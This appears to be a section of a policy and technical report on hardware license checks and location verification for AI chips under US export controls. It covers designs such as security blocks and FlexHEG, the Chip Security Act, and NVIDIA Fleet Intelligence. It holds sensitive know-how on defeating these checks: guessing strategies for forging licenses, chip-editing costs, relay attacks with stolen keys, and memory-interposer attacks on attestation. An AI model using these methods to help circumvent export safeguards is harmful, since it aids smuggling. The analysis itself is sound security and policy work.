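The higher total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible nonces, so the chance is 1.1 × 10^-25 with 10,000 blocks and 1.1 × 10^-26 with 1,000. The error makes no practical difference, because even if 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each tried a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of a single match would be below one in 500 million.

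A biased random number generator matters much more. Suppose a fault leaves only 2^m equally likely nonces, and the issuer has signed 3.65 × 10^13 licenses.

| Unpredictable bits (m) | Chance that a new nonce matches an old license |
|---|---|
| 128 | 1 in 9 × 10^24 |
| 80 | 1 in 33 billion |
| 64 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 48 | 1 in 8 |

How much an owner could gain from a one-in-eight chance depends on when a block issues a new nonce. If blocks issue nonces on request, the owner can unlock them one by one, because each keeps its allowance while the owner works on the others. If they issue nonces only after a valid license or a restart, the owner has to restart the chip for another try, which clears every block's allowance. All 1,000 blocks would then have to match at the same start, which has a chance of about 10^-915.

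That figure assumes the blocks' generators fail independently, but they share the chip's temperature and power supply. An attacker who made all of them repeat the nonces from an earlier startup could reuse a complete set of saved licenses, as iPhone owners did with settable nonces. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block. The result stays unpredictable as long as one source is sound and the others do not depend on it.

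### Counters and shared keys

Petrie would include other kinds of block in each chip so that one weakness does not defeat all of them. One kind needs no random numbers. It forms its nonce from a unique block ID and a count of licenses used, and stores the count in antifuses. Daily licenses would use 1,825 of each block's 2,000 bits over five years, leaving 175 for restarts, or 35 a year. Two licenses a day, the rate in Petrie's nonce calculation, would need 3,650 bits over the same period.

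A chip with 1,000 of these blocks would need two million antifuses. However, the owner can predict the next nonces and obtain licenses in advance, which would shorten the wait after a restart. This also lets the owner stockpile licenses, so the issuer would have to limit how far ahead it signs. Several blocks may also share one high-voltage source for burning antifuses, which makes it even more important to confirm each burn before crediting the allowance.

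Another kind of block protects against quantum computers, which might one day be used to forge the signatures that the main design relies on. The block and the issuer share a 256-bit key, which the issuer uses to authenticate its reply to a random nonce. Petrie cites a circuit for this that takes up 20 square micrometers on an older 40-nanometer process. The figure is probably a unit error, because that area fits only a few dozen gates and the cipher needs thousands.

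Shared keys bring back secrets that an attacker can steal. The issuer must keep a key for every block, and a thief who copied those keys could unlock every block that uses a shared key. Each block stores its own copy in antifuses, a type of memory that manufacturers have long marketed as highly secure. The security company IOActive (2025) showed that an attacker can read data from a widely used antifuse design with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that images and cuts microscopic structures.

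In its simple form, IOActive's method shows only whether at least one of two neighboring bits is a 1. If a random 256-bit key occupied both rows, this would still leave about 152 bits of uncertainty, far too much to guess. The company has identified ways the attack might go further. Petrie would give every block a different key, so stealing a key helps only if the chip still works afterward.

### The block without cryptography

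Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits in antifuses, and the issuer keeps a copy. The nonce selects 50 of these bits, which make up the valid license. Every license therefore reveals part of the secret. Petrie plans for about 100 licenses over five years, enough for monthly renewals and some restarts. By then the owner has seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret.

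A typical new challenge would then include 25 bits that the owner has never seen. There are 2^25, or about 34 million, ways to fill them in, and Petrie adds delays so that each guess takes a second. Trying them all would take about a year.

The estimate fails if the owner can reset the block to get a new challenge. Some challenges have far fewer than 25 unseen bits, and these raise the average chance of success more than the difficult ones lower it. For each requested bit, the owner has a one-half chance of already knowing it and otherwise guesses correctly half the time, so the chance of getting it right is

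1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

The average chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or one in 1.8 million, about 19 times higher than one in 2^25. At one second per challenge, an owner would succeed after 20 days on average. If the delays for generating the nonce and checking the license total two seconds, the average is 41 days.

An owner who can both reset the block and guess repeatedly at one challenge does much better. About one challenge in 2,100 has 13 or fewer unseen bits. Waiting for one of these and then trying the possible values of those bits takes about 90 minutes on average and gives the owner a license for a month.

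| What the block allows | Average time to forge one license |
|---|---|
| Repeated guesses at one challenge with 25 unseen bits | 6 months, or a year at most |
| One guess at each new challenge | 20 days |
| New challenges on request and repeated guesses | 90 minutes |

Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits would raise the time from 90 minutes to only about 25 days. A better fix is to issue a new challenge only after a valid license or when the whole chip restarts. On a chip with 1,000 such blocks, the owner would then have to answer all 1,000 challenges from the same start. The hardest challenge would typically have about 36 unseen bits, and guessing them at one try per second would take around a thousand years.

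### Attacks on many blocks together

Petrie argues that thousands of checks reverse the advantage of attackers, who normally need to find only one weakness. This is true of attacks that have to defeat each checking block separately, but not of those that exploit a logical flaw, because every copy of the same circuit contains it. Petrie would therefore use several independently designed blocks, each small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it follows its specification.

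One proposal is to vary the license-check blocks within a chip, so an attacker has to defeat every kind to use that chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips, so an attacker who defeats one design can use only the chips that have it and has to start again for the rest.

Electrical disturbances are somewhere in between. Suppose a disturbance makes a block accept a false license one time in a hundred, independently of the other blocks. The chance of unlocking 10,000 blocks in one attempt is essentially zero. But if unlocked blocks keep their allowance, the attacker can repeat the disturbance and unlock them all after about a thousand attempts. The design therefore depends on Petrie's proposed detectors, which reset a block's allowance when they sense a disturbance. He would also randomize the timing of the checks so that one disturbance cannot reach many blocks at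 the right moment.

Petrie says in his introduction that an attacker has to defeat every block, but in his description of the design he says the majority. The number depends on what the blocks control. If each block controls one processing core, an attacker who unlocks half of them might be able to use half the chip. If a block controls a route that all the cores share, leaving it locked could stop the whole chip. Petrie recommends checking the finished layout to make sure every path for data or calculation passes through several blocks.

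### The cost of editing a chip

An attacker could also try to cut the check out of the silicon with a focused ion beam, which engineers use to repair prototype chips by cutting and adding tiny connections. Petrie expects this to be difficult on advanced AI chips, because their smallest features are finer than most ion beam machines can edit.

Yonatan Cale asked on LessWrong how much such editing would cost and whether anyone could do it for all the chips in a data center. Jonathan H of TemperSec estimated in reply that one modification would cost less than $1,000 (*All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies*). Universities rent out the machines for $100 to $350 an hour, and an edit takes under an hour, plus about a day of preparation if the attacker edits only one chip.

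Jonathan H also disputed the limit on resolution. He wrote that the common gallium beams can edit features of about 7 nanometers, and that helium beams, which cost three to five times as much, can edit features of 1 or 2 nanometers. He put the H100's smallest features at 9 to 12 nanometers, a figure he took from an AI model. He would work from the back of the chip, where wiring usually isn't in the way, although future chips may have their power lines there.

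If every edit took a full hour, the machine time would cost:

| Edits per chip | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 to $350 | $1 million to $3.5 million |
| 1,000 | $100,000 to $350,000 | $1 billion to $3.5 billion |
| 10,000 | $1 million to $3.5 million | $10 billion to $35 billion |

Petrie's billion-dollar project could easily afford to unlock chips with a single check. With 1,000 blocks per chip, even the lowest cost estimate would take the whole budget, but the margin of security is thin. If practice or automation cut each edit to six minutes, the project could unlock 10,000 of these chips for $100 million to $350 million. At that speed, chips with 10,000 blocks each would bring the cost back to at least $1 billion.

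The risk of damaging the chip while editing it may protect it better than the rental price does. Petrie proposes placing the transistors of each check right beside those of the function it controls, so that an editing mistake ruins both. If each edit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the chip, 37 percent of chips would survive 1,000 edits, but only one in 22,000 would survive 10,000.

Ansari considers editing thousands of chips individually economically implausible, even for a government. The forum estimate supports this for chips with thousands of blocks but contradicts it for chips with only one block. Neither figure comes from an attempt to edit an AI chip. Jonathan H expected to release a fuller study of the costs within two or three months, but it does not appear to have been published.

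He also mentioned easier targets than the processor's own circuits. An attacker might read out a secret key or replace the separate component on the H100's board that checks its firmware. Replacing that component would threaten Petrie's firmware design but not his security blocks, which do not depend on it.

### One guarded processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) concentrate the protection in one place instead of spreading it across the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor is an "interlock" that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the AI chip.

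The guarantee processor is programmable, so it could enforce rules other than a license. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* lists a non-expired license alongside limits on the size of training runs and on the data they use. If governments later agreed on a different rule, they could approve an update, whereas the manufacturer would have to replace any chips whose security blocks are fixed.

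This flexibility brings back the problem of old versions, because an earlier set of rules is still genuine after an update. The guarantee processor therefore needs a ratchet or some other protected record of the current set. Petrie and Aarne also require a reliable real-time clock, for rules that depend on time, and a secure random number generator, which is the only one of these parts that a security block needs.

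Guarantee processors also use nonces to encrypt the data they send one another. With the encryption method that Petrie and Aarne discuss, reusing a nonce with the same key could reveal the key. In their protocol, each processor creates a new random key whenever the chips form a cluster, so a processor that lost its nonce count in a power cut would start again with a different key.

The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip while keeping out an attacker's tools. It might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. If the enclosure detected a breach, it could apply a destructive voltage to the chip or burn antifuses throughout it. O'Gara and colleagues mention a simpler response that some commercial security devices already use, which is to delete a key that the chip needs to start.

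Petrie and Aarne know of four commercial devices with the highest US government rating for physical security. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think that governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate how much this would cost per device. An enclosure's usefulness depends largely on that cost, because a method that costs $1 million per chip would hardly help a smuggler, while one that costs $1,000 would.

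Sending all data through a guarantee processor could also slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's ordinary external connection would take computing power equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's own, compared with 3 percent for the faster links between neighboring chips and 11 percent for the connection to the chip's memory. They therefore favor putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which handles less data and which a data center can replace. But a card is easier to detach from the AI chip, so this version depends heavily on the enclosure.

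The memo states a goal of demonstrating convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but it covers only part of the system. They estimate that a version built into AI chips would take one to four years to reach all leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Security blocks also need new silicon and would face much the same delay.

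*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that using the same chip for computing and security creates a conflict, because manufacturers are reluctant to slow or delay a valuable product to make it more secure. It suggests separate verification hardware. This hardware could help inspectors detect forbidden work, but it could not prevent the use of a stolen chip unless the chip needed it to run.

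### Reused counters and Ansari's ratings

The cheapest option reuses the performance counters already in AI chips. A manufacturer could give a counter a maximum value that each license sets. Ansari compares this with security blocks and FlexHEG as ways to meter a chip's work.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Thousands of independent checks | No single protected boundary |
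| FlexHEG | One boundary that designers can harden | One point of failure |
| Performance counters | Already in the chip | Firmware can reach them |

Ansari classes both FlexHEG and security blocks as "requires R&D." He calls licenses that need approval from several governments "speculative," because nobody has worked out who would hold the keys or what would happen if one government failed to reply.

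Ansari would use performance counters in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate with a domestic regulator, and FlexHEG later, to verify international agreements. This plan omits security blocks, partly because Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each one. Smartcards and payment terminals devote a lot of extra circuitry to detecting disturbances and keeping their power use from revealing secret keys.

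The objection applies only partly to Petrie's main design. Its blocks need the disturbance detectors, but they don't need protection against leaks through power use because they hold no secret key. The blocks with shared keys need both protections. Even if every block took ten times as many transistors as Petrie expects, 1,000 of them would occupy only 0.5 percent of an H100.

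## US export checks: location tests and attestation for AI chips

No AI chip on sale uses any of these licensing designs, but in December 2026 Congress was close to requiring a simpler check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require evidence that exported AI chips have not been diverted, which would help the US government detect smuggling to China and other restricted countries. It would not require a license to run the chips, so a chip that failed the check would keep working.

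### What the Act requires

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to an indictment the week before, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

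Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provision of the committee's text. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

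- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
- periodic assurances from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips
- location checks in which the chip answers a message from a trusted server
- other methods that Commerce finds convincing

The company's assurances, which the Act calls "attestations," are statements by people rather than signed reports from a chip, so Commerce could satisfy the Act with paperwork and site visits alone. Rehman, a blogger who supports the Act's aim, objects that owners may be able to predict "periodic" inspections and move chips before inspectors arrive. The smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia exploited a similar weakness.

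In June 2026 Huizenga offered another version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the annual defense bill. Each version had looser requirements than the one before.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | within 180 days | within one year | within one year |
| Reports to Commerce of suspected diversion or tampering | required within 180 days | required within one year | optional |
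| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years | within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | mandatory | optional | optional |

The June amendment also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. A license check that halts an unlicensed chip hinders its functionality, so the Act would not direct Commerce to require the renewable licenses that CNAS proposed in 2024. However, the amendment does not forbid such licenses, and it leaves Commerce's other export powers unchanged.

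Later assessments might bring the government closer to licensing. Commerce would have to study ways to prevent unauthorized use of chips and estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale. Rohlf and Petrie both considered this cost the most important measure of a license check's strength. But if the Act became law in December 2026, the first of these assessments might not arrive until December 2028, and any requirement based on it could take another two years.

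The June amendment covers only chips for AI data centers and exempts chips in the United States. A chip already abroad would need a mechanism only if its owner re-exported or transferred it. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and existing export powers had failed to deal with foreign rivals' chips.

### The Act in the defense bill

Lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put the Act and two other chip measures into the defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Chow (2026) reported China's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, signaled support for a set of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

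A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. Another measure, which would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, was weakened in the final text, so the June wording of the Chip Security Act is only a guide to what Congress may enact.

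### A timed location test

The Act's most technical option relies on the speed of light. A test has three steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends back the answer.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature with the chip's public key.

If t is the time between sending the nonce and receiving the answer, and c is the speed of light, the distance d to the chip cannot be more than

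d = c × t ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the round trip. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers after 1 ms is at most 150 km away. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fiber, which reduces the limit to about 100 km.

| Time for the round trip | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
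| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

The server should use the larger distance unless the whole route is certain to be fiber, because a smuggler could set up a radio link, which is faster. Even so, the test doesn't need to be very precise to detect chips in the wrong country. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 13 ms for the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 ms, it cannot be on Hainan.

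The owner can delay an answer but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so a chip can appear farther away than it is, but not closer. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer might only mean that the network is busy, so the server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time. The server also has to be reasonably close to the chip, so a worldwide system would need servers in many places.

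The chip's signing time adds to the delay. If the signal takes 1 ms and signing takes 5 ms, the server measures 6 ms and can establish only that the chip is within 900 km. It could subtract the usual 5 ms, but an attacker who had copied the key to a faster computer could then appear up to 750 km closer than they were. Distance-bounding protocols, which Brands and Chaum introduced in 1993, avoid this problem by timing a series of very simple replies. The device signs a record of the exchange afterward, when speed no longer matters.

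A recorded answer fails the test because it contains an old nonce. The server chooses the nonce, so the chip's owner cannot make it repeat the way iPhone owners did when they could set the nonce themselves. The chip also doesn't need to store a record of earlier tests, so the owner has no record to roll back.

An attacker could put a relay beside the server and keep the chip in China. Without the chip's key, the relay would have to forward the nonce to China and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the distance. With a stolen key, the relay could sign the nonce itself and pass the test. One computer near the server could hold the keys of thousands of smuggled chips. The effort this attack takes depends on how hard it is to extract each key, and a flaw in old firmware could make extraction easy, as it did on AMD's server processors.

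Smugglers might disconnect the chip instead of faking an answer, and the server would record only that it had stopped responding. With monthly tests, the authorities would know within about a month that something was wrong. They would still have to find out whether the chip was broken, in storage or in China, and the smuggler could use it in the meantime.

The test also does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips would pass every test. Shepardson and Freifeld cite a former White House official who expects the defense bill to require export licenses for such remote access.

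### Server memory without freshness

A location test is only as reliable as the chip's signature. Attacks described in three studies from 2024 and 2025 defeated the protections of server processors that, like AI chips, sign reports about themselves. All three studies concerned confidential computing, which relies on encrypted memory.

The first version of Intel SGX protected a small area of memory with a tree of counters, so the processor could detect an old copy of the data. Intel and AMD later extended encryption to nearly all of a server's memory but left out the counters because they would have slowed the server down. As a result, the newer processors cannot always tell whether the encrypted data is current. The license 7 example has the same weakness, except that here the attacker restores an old copy of working memory while the computer is running.

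*BadRAM* (2024), by De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, exploited the chip on each memory module that reports the module's size to the processor. The researchers made modules report twice their real size. Two addresses then led to the same physical memory, and the processor guarded only one of them. The researchers could use the other to copy encrypted data and put it back later. On AMD processors with SEV-SNP, a newer version of SEV, they replaced the record of what software a virtual machine had started with. The processor then signed a report certifying a virtual machine that they had altered.

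AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts, and recommended memory modules that lock the size information. Intel's newer processors already ran a similar check. The older version of SGX lacked this check but leaked only the pattern of writes to memory.

A start-up check cannot detect a change that happens later. In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The board behaved normally during start-up and created duplicate addresses afterward. It let them read and alter protected data on Intel processors with the newer, large-memory version of SGX. They also bypassed AMD's fix and again got an altered machine to pass SEV-SNP attestation.

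In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted secret keys without restoring old data. They recorded the encrypted traffic between processors and DDR5, the newest common type of server memory. The processors always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way, so repeated values produced repeated patterns. From these patterns they worked out the keys, including those that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. They could then sign false reports for SGX and for TDX, Intel's feature for protecting whole virtual machines. They also recovered a signing key from software running under AMD's SEV-SNP.

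| Study | Approximate cost of equipment | Type of memory | What the protection lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadRAM* | $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | Freshness, and on AMD a start-up check |
| *Battering RAM* | $50 | DDR4 | Freshness |
| *TEE.fail* | under $1,000 | DDR5 | Encryption that hides repeated values |

In response to the two 2025 studies, Intel and AMD said that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks on the memory connection. That position is easier to defend when the chips are run by a cloud company that guards its buildings and has a reputation to protect. It offers little reassurance to an export regulator, because the likely attacker is the chip's owner.

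### The effect on NVIDIA's attestation

*TEE.fail* also affected NVIDIA's confidential computing, although the researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip. A customer using confidential computing relies on two reports, one from the server's processor and one from the AI chip. The researchers could forge the processor's report and convince a customer that an AI workload was running on a protected machine when it was not. NVIDIA said that physical controls and protections such as Intel's TDX reduce the risk to its chips, but the researchers had defeated TDX.

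Whether a forged processor report can defeat a location test depends on which device signs the answer. The H100's private key is in fuses on the chip, and its memory is inside the same package, so a circuit board placed between a server's processor and memory modules cannot reach either. If the AI chip signs the test's nonce directly, a forged processor report doesn't help a smuggler. But if a program on the server confirms the chip's location, and the regulator trusts that program because of the processor's report, the smuggler could replace the program and forge the report.

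The usage meter for a license check could likewise be a program in the server's protected memory or be built into the AI chip. If it were in the server's memory, the owner might restore an earlier reading without switching the machine off. A meter inside the chip would avoid these particular attacks. The studies do not show that NVIDIA's key is safe from other methods, such as probing the chip or exploiting its firmware.

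### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA announced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers could choose to install a program that sends information about their chips' performance and condition to an NVIDIA service. NVIDIA said the software could not control the chips. Reuters reported that month that NVIDIA had also built a location check based on the delay in messages to its servers. The check would be available first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, because those chips have stronger attestation features.

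A year later NVIDIA made the software compulsory for some customers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on December 1 that non-US "neoclouds," cloud providers that specialize in renting out AI chips, will have to use Fleet Intelligence. The software will verify the identity and location of NVIDIA products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The announcement came days before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate about those controls.

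This is a substantial change from optional monitoring, and it could give regulators evidence before any deadline in the Act. NVIDIA can probably enforce the requirement by withholding future sales and technical support, though that would matter little to a shell company that buys one shipment and disappears. The requirement also covers only one group of customers, so a smuggler who bought chips through another kind of business would not have to install the software.

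The reliability of the location evidence will depend on details that NVIDIA has not made public. The owner controls the server that runs the monitoring program, and could alter the program or feed it false information. A signature from the AI chip on a new nonce would be much harder to fake than a location that the server reports.

### The case for and against a requirement

The Act's sponsors argue that the government should know where the country's most sensitive exports go. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says the country needs confidence that advanced chips do not reach the Chinese military. The US House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) also argues that if officials could detect smuggling more easily, they might allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. Six companies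 made a similar case in a letter to congressional leaders, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that rushed requirements could damage trust in American chips. In a separate letter, CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with industry engineers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology before writing any requirement into law.

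Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026 that NVIDIA had been more confident in private, where its representatives said they could implement the Act's measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview and notes that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster's account is therefore hard to check, but less than three weeks after the interview NVIDIA decided to require location checks from neoclouds, which supports it.

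The SIA's objection also applied more strongly to the original bill than to the June amendment, which lets Commerce accept audits and does not direct it to require new hardware. It now seems largely settled that a chip can answer a timed message, but it is much less clear how hard it will be for smugglers to falsify the answers. A letter from the office of Senator Cotton, the bill's Senate sponsor, concedes that "no tool is foolproof."

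The most detailed independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It compares ways of locating chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and rates timed messages and physical inspections above inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips. Inspections cost more as the number of chips grows, so CSET prefers a central system of timed messages, with inspectors following up on suspicious results.

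CSET concludes that such a system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also finds significant shortcomings that it believes policymakers have not considered enough. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require a particular one.

Two of CSET's recommendations address problems that better cryptography cannot solve. One is to make a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales, because a measured location is useless without an approved one to compare it with. The other is to have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence does not follow the second recommendation if NVIDIA runs the servers, because NVIDIA would be checking its own customers.

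### Kill switches and licenses

NVIDIA's strongest public objection is to any mechanism that could turn a chip off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. A few days later David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that NVIDIA's chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government encryption device that let the authorities decrypt messages and turned out to have security flaws. He considers a phone's remote-wipe feature different because the owner controls it.

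This is a serious argument against a remote shut-off command, since anyone who learned how to send the command could disable every chip that accepted it. It applies less directly to offline licensing, because someone who stole the issuer's signing key could not use it to cancel licenses that the chips already had. But the issuer could still stop signing licenses for political reasons, and a foreign buyer could reasonably regard that as a slow kill switch controlled by the United States.

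The June amendment largely follows NVIDIA's position, but Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America. It would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. If the check happened only when a chip joined a network, an owner could avoid it by keeping the chip disconnected. An offline license would prevent this, and its issuer could require a recent location test before renewing it.
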